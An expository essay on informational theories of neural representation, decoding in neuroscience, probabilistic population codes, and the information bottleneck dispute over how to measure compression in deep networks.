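Eliasmith and Marius Usher both propose that a state represents whatever it depends on most strongly. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, set out Usher's version, published in 2001. A state Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if and only if, for every other candidate j,

1. P(Rᵢ|Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ|Sⱼ), and
2. P(Sᵢ|Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ|Rⱼ).

Condition 1 requires Sᵢ to make this state more probable than any other candidate stimulus does. Under condition 2, this state must also make Sᵢ more probable than any other state does. If dogs trigger a "dog" population more reliably than wolves or fat cats do, the population meets condition 1 for dogs. A "mammal" population may also respond to dogs, but its activity makes a dog less probable than activity in the "dog" population does, so it fails condition 2 for dogs. Both conditions compare pointwise mutual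 information in simplified form.

Applied to the first cell, the conditions give these contents.

| Candidates and bars shown | Two spikes | One spike | No spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientations, high contrast only | Vertical | Horizontal | Never occurs |
| Orientations, low contrast only | Never occurs | Vertical | Horizontal |
| Orientations, all four bars | Vertical | Nothing | Horizontal |
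| Contrasts, all four bars | High | Nothing | Low |
| Individual bars, all four | Vertical high | Nothing | Horizontal low |
| Drives, all four bars | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A single spike represents horizontal in one experiment and vertical in another. In three more, it represents nothing because two candidates tie. So the conditions give definite answers only after someone has fixed both the list of candidates and the range of circumstances.

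Eliasmith tries to fix the circumstances under which dependence is measured. On his account, the causes with the "highest statistical dependence with the neural responses under all stimulus conditions" determine a response's content, so an experimenter can't change that content by holding the contrast constant. What a response refers to on a given occasion is a separate matter. It refers to the cause with the highest dependence under the conditions at that moment. If an experimenter flashes several stationary lights in quick succession, the fly's H1 neuron responds as if something were moving. The response refers to the flashes, but it still means that something is moving at a certain velocity, because the neuron's responses depend most on velocity over all conditions. The neuron therefore misrepresents the flashes.

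If all four bars are equally common, this account makes the first cell represent drive, at 1.5 bits, rather than orientation or contrast, at 0.5 bits each. That may be right, and calling it an orientation cell may have been a mistake, but drive is a variable made to fit the cell. Because the count always equals the drive, the cell can never misrepresent it. The same problem arises in the fly example. "Velocity, or flashes that look like it" would match the neuron's responses at least as well as velocity does, and if that is the content, the neuron did not misrepresent anything. Eliasmith acknowledges this problem and addresses it elsewhere.

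Limiting the candidates to simple yes-or-no properties doesn't help. The four bars can be divided into two pairs in three ways. Two of these are by orientation and by contrast, and the spike count carries 0.5 bits about each. The third pairs the vertical high-contrast bar with the horizontal low-contrast one. These two bars produce two spikes or none, while the others always produce one, so the count carries 1 bit about which pair a bar belongs to. A defender could exclude this third property as unnatural, much as the philosopher Robert Rupert restricts a similar theory to natural kinds. But then the choice of variable would depend on that restriction, when the statistics were supposed to settle it.

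One of Artiga and Sebastián's four objections to theories of this kind concerns frequent error. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. Suppose a brain state occurs in 60 per cent of a predator's encounters with either insect, and 60 per cent of the insects are droneflies and the rest are bees. Most occurrences of the state are then responses to droneflies. Intuitively, the state still represents bees, or danger, because it is otherwise hard to explain why the predator passes up harmless food. But an encounter with either insect is equally likely to trigger the state, so bees fail condition 1. If bees evolved to look slightly less like they do now, these theories would imply that the state represents droneflies.

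They also object that, under such theories, killing some bees can change what an animal represents. This objection doesn't seem to apply to Usher's conditions in the case they describe, because killing bees doesn't affect how often a bee triggers the state. It does apply to broader categories. For example, how often a vertical bar makes the cell produce two spikes depends on how many vertical bars have high contrast.

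The next objection is that a brain state usually depends most strongly on causes too close to it to be what it represents. Neurons in the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, normally depend more strongly on earlier visual neurons than on faces, so the theories imply that they represent those earlier neurons. Eliasmith excludes causes linked to the state by a computation inside the system. Artiga and Sebastián reply that one can't identify such computations without already knowing which states are representations, and that the rule would still allow external causes such as light or face-like appearances. It would also exclude too much, because some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body.

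Artiga and Sebastián's last objection is that dependence can't explain why anything is a representation, because everything with causes and effects carries information about them, including heart cells. They suggest adding a notion of function, so that a state can have the function of representing something distant even if it depends more strongly on something near.

### Several contents at once

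The remaining objection is that Usher's conditions allow each state only one content and each content only one state, while Artiga and Sebastián give examples of both kinds of overlap. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can affect the eye's receptors identically. If one of them triggers a cortical state slightly more often, the theory implies that the state represents only that light, however common the other is. One network in visual cortex and another in auditory cortex might also both represent the path of a moving object. Under condition 2, only the network that makes the path more probable can represent it.

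This seems to fail for population codes, because thousands of cells in visual cortex respond to vertical stripes and condition 2 would make only the most reliable one represent them. The pair of cells in the earlier example raises the opposite problem, since it carries a full bit about orientation and a full bit about contrast. If populations routinely have several contents at once, a naturalistic theory, which explains content by statistics, causes or functions, can't reduce those contents to one.

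Defenders of these theories have a fair answer to the problem of redundant cells. Condition 2 can compare the possible responses of one population with each other, instead of comparing different populations. The visual and auditory networks then no longer compete, and neither do the thousands of cells. But the "dog" and "mammal" populations don't compete either, so something else has to explain why activity in the "mammal" population doesn't represent dogs.

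For the two lights, Rupert would allow a state to represent several things if they trigger it about equally often and everything else triggers it much less often. A single spike from the first cell would then represent "vertical with low contrast, or horizontal with high contrast", instead of nothing. Artiga and Sebastián object that this erases the difference between an ambiguous state and a systematic mistake. The predator's state would represent "bee or dronefly", so avoiding droneflies would never be an error.

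A response that carries information about both orientation and contrast is much less of a threat to determinate content than one whose content is "vertical or high contrast", because with "or" a mistake can always be counted as correct under another alternative. The pair responds with two spikes and one spike only when the bar is vertical and high-contrast. The content of that response can be "vertical and high contrast", just as a point on a map gives both a latitude and a longitude. A theory can give the response determinate content without reducing these to one property, but it needs a fact about what each of them is.

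One could also assign contents to parts of the pattern. The difference between the two counts carries 1 bit about orientation and none about contrast, and the reverse is true of the sum, so each depends most on a familiar property. But the first cell's count is also part of the pattern, and it depends most on the drive. The statistics of the pair give no reason to prefer the sum and difference to the separate counts, though a cell elsewhere in the brain that responds to the difference might.

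## Decoded but not used: when information counts as representation

If a cell responded to the difference between two other cells' counts, that would settle what the counts represent. Most experimenters don't look for such a cell, and instead train a decoder on a computer. If the decoder works, that alone doesn't show that the brain represents whatever the decoder recovered.

Brain imaging relies heavily on this inference. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. To find out whether a region distinguishes two striped patterns, researchers show each pattern many times and record one number per voxel on every trial. If a linear decoder trained on some of the trials labels the rest better than chance, the region carries information about the patterns. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017)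 object to the further claim that successful decoding is strong evidence about what the activity represents. They call this claim the decoder's dictum.

### What a decoder picks up

One of their counterexamples comes from a motion experiment by Seymour and colleagues (2009), in which a decoder identified what people were watching with 86 per cent accuracy from V1, but only 65 per cent from the human counterpart of the monkey's MT. By the dictum, V1 should be the better candidate for representing motion, even though most cells in MT respond to the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in V1 do.

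Such a result is possible because the measurement is coarse. If a voxel contained equal numbers of cells for every preferred direction, its total response would be the same whichever way the dots moved, and a decoder could not recover the direction from it, however finely each cell was tuned. A slight imbalance would be enough for the decoder to succeed. A later study found that V1 and its neighbours, unlike MT, have a bias in how they respond to different directions, and Ritchie and colleagues think this bias probably explains the scores. If so, the decoder relies on a quirk of the cortical map rather than on the way the brain encodes motion.

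Defenders of the dictum usually restrict it to linear decoders, because whatever these recover is supposedly in a form the brain can use. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear decoder will find almost any weighted sum that separates the conditions, and nothing restricts it to the sum that the brain computes. (In brain imaging it also sums voxels, which no neuron receives as input.)

A failure to decode information from a brain area also does not show that the information is absent. In some of the macaque's face areas, single neurons distinguish individual faces well, but a decoder applied to brain scans of the same areas failed to identify whose face the animal was seeing.

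One improvement is to check whether the decoder succeeds on the same trials as the subject. Williams and colleagues (2007) scanned people while they discriminated shapes. A decoder could recover the shape's category from both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects. Decoding from the early areas worked whether or not the person answered correctly, but decoding from the later area worked only when they did. This suggests that only the information in the later area guided the answers.

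Ritchie and colleagues want more than a match between decoding and accuracy, because a region can carry information that correlates with behaviour in a format that other areas would have to transform before using it. They propose testing whether the arrangement of the activity patterns predicts behaviour through a psychological model. In one such model, people decide faster when the evidence lies further from the boundary between two answers. Two studies found that people did categorise an object faster when its activity pattern lay further from the decoder's boundary. Unlike a match with accuracy alone, this result supports a particular account of how the brain reads the patterns. But a region the brain doesn't use for the task could show the same relationship if its activity reflected that of the region in use, and Ritchie and colleagues don't claim that such findings are conclusive.

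Decoding is still evidence of representation. To represent a property by carrying information about it, a population must carry some, and a decoder that succeeds on fresh trials shows that it does. Decoders also detect information that is lost when activity is averaged. In 2001, Haxby and colleagues recovered information about faces from visual cortex even after excluding the area that specialises in faces.

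The strength of successful decoding as evidence that a region represents a property depends on how often decoders succeed in regions that don't represent it. Suppose they succeed in 90 per cent of the regions that represent the property and in 60 per cent of those that don't. A success then multiplies the odds that a region represents the property by only 1.5. Comparing the scores of two regions is even riskier. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* that a poor score may only mean that the decoder is badly suited to that region.

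### Populations that carry their own uncertainty

A decoder usually returns one best guess, but a brain often also needs an estimate of how reliable that guess is. Someone who sees and touches a bar should rely more on touch in dim light. Shea (2014), in *Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors*, cites an experiment by Ernst and Banks (2002) in which people judged the height of a bar by sight and touch, and weighted each sense according to its reliability.

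Probabilistic population codes, which Wei Ji Ma and colleagues described in 2006, are a proposal for how neurons could do this. The simplest version assumes that the neurons fluctuate independently with Poisson noise, for which the variance of a cell's count equals its average. Let neuron i have a preferred height sᵢ and the bell-shaped tuning curve

fᵢ(s) = g exp[−(s − sᵢ)² / 2σ²],

where σ is the width of the curve and g its peak. For independent Poisson neurons, the probability of the counts r₁, r₂ and so on, given the height s, is the product of the terms fᵢ(s)^rᵢ exp[−fᵢ(s)] / rᵢ!. If the preferred heights are densely and evenly spaced, the curves add up to nearly the same total at every height, so the factors exp[−fᵢ(s)] together don't favour any height. If all heights were also equally probable beforehand, then

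log P(s|r) = Σᵢ rᵢ log fᵢ(s) + constant = −Σᵢ rᵢ(s − sᵢ)² / 2σ² + constant.

Write R for the total number of spikes and ŝ for the average preferred height, weighted by the counts: ŝ = Σᵢ rᵢsᵢ / R. Completing the square gives

P(s|r) ∝ exp[−R(s − ŝ)² / 2σ²],

which is a bell curve centred on ŝ with variance σ²/R. The pattern of spikes determines the estimate, and their number determines its uncertainty. With σ = 20 mm, 25 spikes leave a typical error of 4 mm and 100 spikes leave 2 mm. If brighter light makes every cell fire more, the curve narrows automatically.

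Now let population A respond to sight and population B to touch, with matching tuning curves and independent noise. Combining the evidence means multiplying the two probabilities, which is the same as adding their logarithms:

log P(s|r_A, r_B) = Σᵢ (r_Aᵢ + r_Bᵢ) log fᵢ(s) + constant.

A third population can therefore combine the senses just by adding the counts of matching cells. Its estimate and variance are

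ŝ = (R_A ŝ_A + R_B ŝ_B) / (R_A + R_B) and σ² / (R_A + R_B).

Suppose sight produces 75 spikes and an estimate of 50 mm, while touch produces 25 spikes and an estimate of 54 mm. Adding the two sets of spikes together gives an estimate of 51 mm with a typical error of 2 mm, compared with 2.3 mm for sight alone and 4 mm for touch alone. A system that kept only the two separate estimates would have no reason to prefer 51 mm to the midpoint, 52 mm.

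The number of spikes measures uncertainty correctly only if the assumptions hold. If the population inherits an error of 2 mm from its input, as with differential correlations, 100 spikes still imply a typical error of 2 mm, but the true error is 2.8 mm. The spikes also don't include how probable each height was beforehand, so if short bars are more common, the brain has to add that information from elsewhere.

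### Why Shea thinks information isn't enough

The same arithmetic works over time. Beck and colleagues (2008) modelled monkeys that judge moving dots and earn a reward for looking in the right direction. In their account, MT activity at each moment represents a probability for every direction. The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) adds up the MT activity, so the distribution in LIP narrows as evidence accumulates. A later stage then picks the most probable direction and triggers an eye movement.

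Shea accepts this account and thinks it supports part of Skyrms's view, since a single pattern of spikes can have a whole probability distribution as its content. But he denies that the information in a signal fully determines its content. LIP activity also carries information about the spikes in MT, the light on the retina, the number of coherently moving dots, the coming eye movement, and a single best direction, which the older theory said such populations represent. Beck and colleagues single out the probabilities because calculating with them would explain how the monkey earns nearly as many rewards as the evidence allows.

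Shea concludes more generally that a state's content is the part of the information it carries that the system relies on to succeed at its task. The monkey's brain came to work this way by learning from rewards, and that history ties the content to the task. MT activity also correlates a little with the direction of the rewarded eye movement. But if it represented that direction, it would do so very inaccurately, and inaccurate representations wouldn't explain why the monkey does so well.

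On Skyrms's account, the probabilities of the world's states, together with the sender's and receiver's strategies, fix the content of a signal. Those strategies already include how the receiver responds, but Shea also requires facts about which responses are beneficial and how the benefit keeps the arrangement in place. Skyrms allows that some signals have a purpose of this kind, but he treats it as an addition to content they already have. Shea's case is strongest against the claim that information alone explains which content neuroscientists attribute. Skyrms could still say that his lists describe a more basic content that even unused activity has.

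### Worse encoding, better transmission

Mouse visual cortex distinguishes tilts far more finely than mice do in behavioural tests. Much of what a population encodes may therefore never affect what the animal does. A change that reduces the information in a population can also increase the amount that a downstream neuron passes on, so encoding more information does not always make more available for use.

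This can happen because a neuron's voltage leaks away within milliseconds. An isolated input spike may have no effect, while two that arrive together make the neuron fire. In the table's example, a reader fires only when both of its inputs fire in the same brief moment, and each input is somewhat more likely to fire for picture A than for picture B. The table compares independent inputs with inputs that always fire together, using the square of d′ over 100 moments to measure how well the pictures can be told apart.

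| Chance that an input fires (A, B) | Inputs | Square of d′ from the inputs | Square of d′ from the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10% | Independent | 16 | 3.7 |
| 20%, 10% | Always together | 8 | 8 |
| 90%, 80% | Independent | 16 | 15 |
| 90%, 80% | Always together | 8 | 8 |

Making the inputs fire together always halves the information they encode, because the second input then repeats the first. But when the inputs fire rarely, it more than doubles the information in the reader's output, because independent inputs seldom coincide and the reader misses most of their spikes. When the inputs fire often, coincidences are common anyway, so the correlation only reduces the information in the output. In every row, the reader transmits at most as much information as the inputs encode.

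Ibáñez-Berganza, Bondanelli and Panzeri (2025), in *Theory of enhanced-by-coincidence neural information transmission*, analysed a more realistic version. Their model has any number of input neurons and one reader whose voltage rises with each input spike, leaks away, and triggers a spike at a threshold. They chose correlations that always lower the encoded information. The reader still distinguished two stimuli better with correlated inputs when the input firing rates were low enough, the responses to the two stimuli differed enough and the correlations were fairly strong.

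In their explanation, a reader with weak input is below its threshold most of the time, so a chance surplus of input adds more output spikes than an equal shortfall removes. Correlations make the surpluses and shortfalls larger. The reader therefore fires more, and the gap between its responses to the two stimuli can widen. Its output also becomes more variable, which is why the benefit depends on the conditions.

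The experimental evidence comes from recordings of mouse cortex during perceptual decisions, which *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* (Koren and Panzeri, 2026) reviews. In these studies, correlations between neurons reduced the encoded information, yet they were stronger on trials where the mouse chose correctly. Better encoding can't explain this, so Koren and Panzeri suggest that brains give up some encoded information so that more information reaches the next stage. The recordings fit that explanation but don't establish it, since alertness might both strengthen correlations and improve the mouse's judgement. A direct test would be to change the correlations while keeping each cell's firing rate the same, and check whether the mouse's choices change.

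### Four criteria for representation

Pohl and colleagues sort the evidence that neuroscientists offer for representation under four headings. They measure three of these with entropy, H, and mutual information, I. For a response r, a feature of interest s and some other feature n:

- Sensitivity is I(s;r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.
- Specificity is I(s;r) / H(r), the share of the response's variability that carries information about the feature.
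- Invariance is 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s). It is 1 if the other feature makes no difference to the response once s is fixed.
- Functionality means that later processing uses the response as a source of information about the feature.

The two cells that responded to bars show how the first three work when all four bars appear equally often.

| Response | Candidate feature | Sensitivity | Specificity | Invariance to contrast |
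|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cell | Orientation | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| First cell | Drive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both cells | Orientation | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Difference between the cells | Orientation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(Where the feature fixes the response completely, the formula for invariance divides zero by zero. Pohl and colleagues count a case of this kind as full invariance.)

These measures explain why calling the first cell an orientation cell seems wrong. It is only half as sensitive to orientation as it could be, and contrast accounts for everything that orientation leaves unexplained. But drive, a variable made to fit the cell, and orientation, as a reading of the difference, both get the maximum score. The scores also depend on which features the experimenter includes.

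Establishing functionality requires causal evidence, because an area into which activity merely spills over may carry information about the stimulus and even predict the animal's choices without contributing to them. Pohl and colleagues give most weight to experiments that alter the activity while the stimulus and task stay the same. In 1990, Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated MT neurons that preferred one direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports shifted toward that direction. Damage to MT also impairs the perception of motion. These results give the claim that MT represents motion causal support that no decoding score could provide.

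The four criteria don't amount to a definition, and Pohl and colleagues set no thresholds for them. They distinguish a decoder, which measures information, from a model of the neural code, which describes how the brain itself gets a value from the activity. Unlike many supporters of the dictum, they see no reason to assume that the code is linear, since networks of neurons can compute very complicated functions. A good model of the code should also predict particular mistakes. If somebody reports a tilt of 25 degrees when the stripes are at 30, either the activity stood for 25 degrees or the error arose later.

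### Does content explain anything?

The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that content belongs in such explanations. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs her argument and replies to it. In Egan's view, a full explanation of a mental ability specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, how it computes it, and what its states normally vary with in the environment. Saying that a state represents an edge or a face is a "gloss" that helps readers see why the theory matters. Content would be explanatory only if scientists used it to tell states apart and something other than their convenience determined it, and she thinks it meets neither condition.

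Heemskerk accepts both conditions and argues that Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of macaque face cells meets them. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape (such as hairline and eye positions) and 25 for its appearance (such as skin texture) once differences in shape were removed. Every cell they modelled multiplied these numbers by its own weights and added up the results. Some cells gave most weight to shape and others to appearance. According to Heemskerk, the two types compute the same function, so only their content distinguishes them.

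This seems the weaker half of the reply. Weighted sums with different weights are different functions, just as doubling a number differs from tripling it. Heemskerk anticipates the point and answers that no mathematical principle determines the weights, which come from how the cells respond to real faces. But Egan's theory already includes the facts about what each state varies with, which she could use to explain the weights without mentioning content.

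Heemskerk's answer to the second condition is stronger. A state varies with too many things for all of them to be its content, since faces, for example, usually come with hands. He narrows the candidates by asking what the system can detect and what its later stages can decode. Suppose that a cell fires at 50 spikes per second for green and 100 for blue, but the cells that read it can't distinguish any rate above 50 from 50. An experimenter can tell the colours apart from the recording, but the animal can't do so from this cell. This limit comes from the animal and doesn't depend on how scientists like to present their work.

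Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from about 200 cells and suggested that the brain reads the cells in the same linear way. Heemskerk admits that this still needs testing and that the cells represent only technically defined shapes and appearances, not faces in the everyday sense. Even if the brain reads the cells that way, Egan could accept every fact about what later stages decode and still decline to call it content. The disagreement would then be partly about the word "content", though Heemskerk would have shown that scientists' convenience is not the only limit on its use.

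### What a reader settles

The statistics alone could not show that the two bar cells represent orientation. But if a downstream cell responds to the difference between their counts, that is a reason to say that the pair represents orientation for that cell.

Having a reader doesn't settle whether MT represents the direction of the dots or the direction its input indicates, because MT passes any error in its input on to the reader. Shea's appeal to success favours the direction of the dots, since the monkey is rewarded when its choice matches that direction.

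The monkey's success leaves open exactly what LIP activity represents. In the experiment that Beck and colleagues modelled, every direction earned the same reward, so the activity could represent either how probable each direction was or how much reward to expect from choosing it. In other experiments, reward size strongly affected LIP neurons, which supports the expected-reward interpretation. A later experiment suggested that the neurons respond to how important a stimulus is, whether it is good or bad. Shea also admits that two different accounts of the computation might explain the monkey's success equally well. He knows of no argument that such rival accounts must always exist, and he expects experiments to decide between them.

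The drawback of this approach is that content no longer depends on the signal alone. Rewiring the readers could change what the population represents without altering any of its responses, and a slice of cortex in a dish, cut off from every reader, might carry plenty of information but represent nothing. Even with a complete recording of the population's spikes, researchers would therefore still need to find out which cells receive them and how the animal benefits as a result before they could determine what the population represents.

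## The information bottleneck dispute: measuring bits in a deep network

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network, repeat any input, and look up which units connect to which. In 2017, two researchers used this access to plot how many bits each layer of a small network carried about the input and the labels at every stage of training. They concluded that the network first learned the labels and then discarded much of its information about the input. Critics soon traced most of the second stage to how the pair had measured bits.

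### Fitting, then compressing

The plots are based on the information bottleneck, an idea about good summaries that Tishby and others published in 1999. Let X be the input, Y the label the network should give it, and T the activations of one layer. A good T carries a lot of information about Y and little else about X, so I(T;Y) should be high and I(X;T) low. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs can discard the colour of the sofa they sit on.

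In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) looked for this trade-off in a network whose layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. The network learned to give a yes-or-no label to each of 4,096 equally likely input patterns, so the input X had an entropy of 12 bits and the label Y had at most 1. Each hidden unit took a weighted sum of its inputs and passed it through tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1.

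To calculate I(X;T) and I(T;Y), they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's activation fell in. They then plotted the two quantities against each other, tracing a path for each layer during training. Both quantities rose at first, then I(X;T) fell over a much longer period. The version of the paper in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) adds that the layers ended very close to the best trade-off the theory allows.

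The theory's supporters also proposed that compression explains why deep networks generalise, that is, why they do well on examples they were not trained on. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights using a few randomly chosen examples at a time.

### The same test with different units

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the original code and got the same two phases, as they report in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018). They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which outputs zero when the weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. With this change, I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Using a different estimation method, they found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in a larger network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten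 digits.

A model with a single hidden unit shows why. When the unit's weight is small, its activations are close to zero and occupy few bins. As the weight grows, they spread over more bins and the measured information rises. When the weight is very large, tanh outputs a value close to −1 or 1 for nearly every input, so the activations fall into the two end bins and the measured information drops to about 1 bit. Networks generally start with small weights that grow during training, so tanh units tend to go through this sequence. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading as the weight grows.

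Compression didn't track generalisation either.

| Network | Compression | Performance on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, full training set | Yes | Good |
| tanh, 30% of the data | Yes | Worse than on the training data |
| ReLU | No | Good |
| Linear, first case | No | Good |
| Linear, second case | No | Poor |

The compression also did not depend on randomness in training. The tanh network compressed about as much when Saxe and colleagues computed each weight update from all the examples at once, which removes that randomness.

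One result was close to the original intuition. In a task where only 30 of the 100 inputs mattered for the answer, the layer's information about the other 70 rose briefly and then fell, even though its total information about the input never fell. The drop happened while the network was learning the task, rather than in a later phase.

### Where the lost bits went

The choice of unit matters so much because the plotted quantity was not I(X;T). The real I(X;T) is the average drop in the input's entropy once the activations are known:

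I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T).

If a deterministic layer gives different inputs different activations, however small the differences, T determines X exactly. Then H(X|T) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(X), which is 12 bits for the 4,096 patterns. This value is the same in every such layer before, during and after training.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that with tanh units, two different inputs produce exactly the same activations only for a vanishingly small set of weights, even when later layers have fewer units. If the input is continuous, I(X;T) is typically infinite, because an exact activation specifies some property of the input to unlimited decimal places, and each further digit can add up to 3.3 bits.

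An example with four inputs shows how binning can make the estimated mutual information rise and then fall. The inputs are −3, −1, 1 and 3, all equally likely, and one tanh unit multiplies its input by a weight w that grows during training. The true mutual information between input and output is always 2 bits.

| Weight w | Activations | Bits with bins 0.5 wide | Bits with bins 0.01 wide |
|---|---|---|---|
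| 0.1 | −0.291, −0.100, 0.100, 0.291 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −0.905, −0.462, 0.462, 0.905 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.99999, −0.964, 0.964, 0.99999 | 1 | 2 |

With wide bins, the unit's information about its input seems to rise and then fall by half, but with narrow bins it doesn't seem to change. If w reaches 5, the narrow bins merge the inputs too, because the two positive activations then differ by only about 0.0001. A later layer with large enough weights could still separate them.

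The real network behaves the same way. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the 2017 plots with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves approached a constant 12 bits. Saxe and colleagues made the bins as fine as the computer's rounding, which allows roughly four billion values per unit. The information then stayed at 12 bits in most layers and fell only in the smallest layers, near the very end of training. They also tried spacing the bins evenly in the weighted sum instead of the activation, which puts more bins where tanh flattens out. With these bins, most layers of the tanh network no longer compressed.

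So the true I(X;T) doesn't help us find out what a layer represents. A tanh layer with random weights carries all 12 bits, just as a trained one does. Overlap between features in superposition doesn't lower I(X;T) unless it makes two different inputs produce exactly the same activations.

### Noise that belongs to the network

Putting nearby activations in one bin has much the same effect as adding noise that blurs them together. But nothing in the original network corresponds to this noise, so the investigator has to choose its size.

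Saxe and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Dividing w₁ by ten and multiplying w₂ by ten leaves every output unchanged, but it changes the information measured in the middle layer. If the input has a variance of 1 and an investigator adds imaginary noise of variance 1 to the middle layer's value, that layer carries 3.3 bits about the input when w₁ = 10 and 0.5 bits when w₁ = 1. This measure therefore depends on the units of the activations, much as Fisher information depends on the units of the stimulus.

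Goldfeld and colleagues put the noise into the network itself. They added a small random number to every hidden unit's output, both in training and afterwards:

T = f(T′) + Z,

where T′ is the previous layer and Z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation β. Now I(X;T) is finite and can really change. Rescaling the weights is no longer harmless, because a larger w₂ also amplifies the noise. The noise did little damage in an image network trained on MNIST, which made about 50 errors on the validation images with no noise, with β = 0.05 and with β = 0.1.

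With noise, the information in a layer is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable groups of activations. Their smallest example is a single tanh unit that has to separate the input 3 from −3, −1 and 1. As its weight grows, the four activations first move apart, and then the three that share a label merge one after another. The information is 2 bits when all four are distinct, 1.5 bits after the first merger and 0.81 bits after the second. With much more noise, the three are never distinguishable, so the information only rises as the fourth moves away from them. So even in a network with real noise, whether a layer compresses depends on how much noise there is.

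The noisy version of the 2017 network did compress, and the information fell when activations for inputs with the same label bunched together. Goldfeld and colleagues then retrained it with a constraint that kept the weights from growing as they usually do. The bunching and the compression both disappeared, but accuracy on new examples was 98 per cent, compared with 97 per cent before. In the unconstrained network, test error had begun to rise late in training while two layers were still compressing.

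They concluded that compression reflects clustering, and that the earlier plots of deterministic networks had been tracking clustering too. Clustering depends on the distances between activations, so it can increase while the true mutual information stays constant. But binned information isn't always a good measure of clustering. In the MNIST network, even two bins per unit gave nearly every one of 10,000 images its own pattern, so the binned information barely changed. Measuring the distances directly showed that activations for images of the same digit had moved closer together.

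### Later verdicts

Clustering can also occur without saturating units. Goldfeld and colleagues produced it in a linear network and in a small one with a non-saturating relative of ReLU. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) adapted the estimation method to the range of the activations and also found compression without saturation. The amount of compression varied greatly between networks that differed only in their initial weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation.

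Some networks round their activations, so the bins are part of the network itself. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) calculates mutual information exactly for networks of this kind. Compression appeared in the output layer and, with tanh, in the last hidden layer, but not in ReLU hidden layers. Larger networks lost no information even at low precision, because they had enough units to give each input its own pattern.

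These results leave little support for the claim that deep networks in general learn by compressing their input. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* describes the two-phase hypothesis as only partially verified, for tiny networks or special types. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the compression in tanh networks "not a genuine information-theoretic effect" and proposes rebuilding the theory around synergy, the extra predictive power that inputs have when combined. That description of compression fits the original deterministic networks but is too strong for noisy or rounded ones, which can lose bits.

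### Stretching the space near a boundary

A measure of total bits also can't show where in the input space a layer has made its representations more similar, but Fisher information can, because it is defined at each point in that space. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) uses it to describe how training changes a layer.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal start from categorical perception, in which people find it easier to tell apart two similar stimuli on opposite sides of a category boundary than two equally similar stimuli within one category. They show that minimising a classifier's standard training error, averaged over the data, implies maximising the mutual information between the categories and the activity just before the decision layer. This is the bottleneck's I(T;Y), but I(X;T) does not have to be small.

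In wide networks with a little noise, this maximum constrains the layer's geometry. Suppose the inputs vary along a property x. The categorical Fisher information measures how fast the category probabilities change with x:

F_cat(x) = Σ_y P′(y|x)² / P(y|x),

where P′ is the rate of change. After optimal learning, the Fisher information of the neural activity about x follows F_cat. Take two categories where the probability of the second is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At the boundary, where each has a probability of 50 per cent, F_cat is 0.25. Where the second category is 99 per cent certain, it is about 0.01. If the neural information matched this exactly, the typical error in estimating x would be five times smaller at the boundary than deep inside the category.

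This is because noise does the most harm near a boundary, where a small error changes the answer. Training therefore expands the space of activations near the boundary and contracts it elsewhere, which is the kind of clustering that the bottleneck plots had reflected. (If one category is more spread out than the other, the peak of F_cat lies slightly to one side of the boundary.) Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal confirmed the match numerically in toy problems and on MNIST. Their theory describes a network that has adapted to the full distribution of inputs, so it doesn't explain how networks generalise from a limited number of examples, which the bottleneck theory was meant to explain.

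Changing the units of x also doesn't affect whether the neural and the categorical Fisher information match, because it multiplies both by the same factor. But a match doesn't show that x is what the layer represents, because the categories came from whoever labelled the data.

### What a sample can certify

In larger networks, mutual information may be impossible to measure even when it is well defined. Researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of examples, and McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on what any such estimate can guarantee.

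Consider a method that takes N examples and returns a lower bound on the mutual information. Suppose that the bound is correct at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever distribution the examples come from. For any N of 50 or more, and on any data, there is then at least a 96 per cent chance that the method returns no more than

2 ln N + 5

nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. That comes to 27 bits for a thousand examples, 47 for a million and 67 for a billion. Certifying 100 bits would take some 90 trillion examples.

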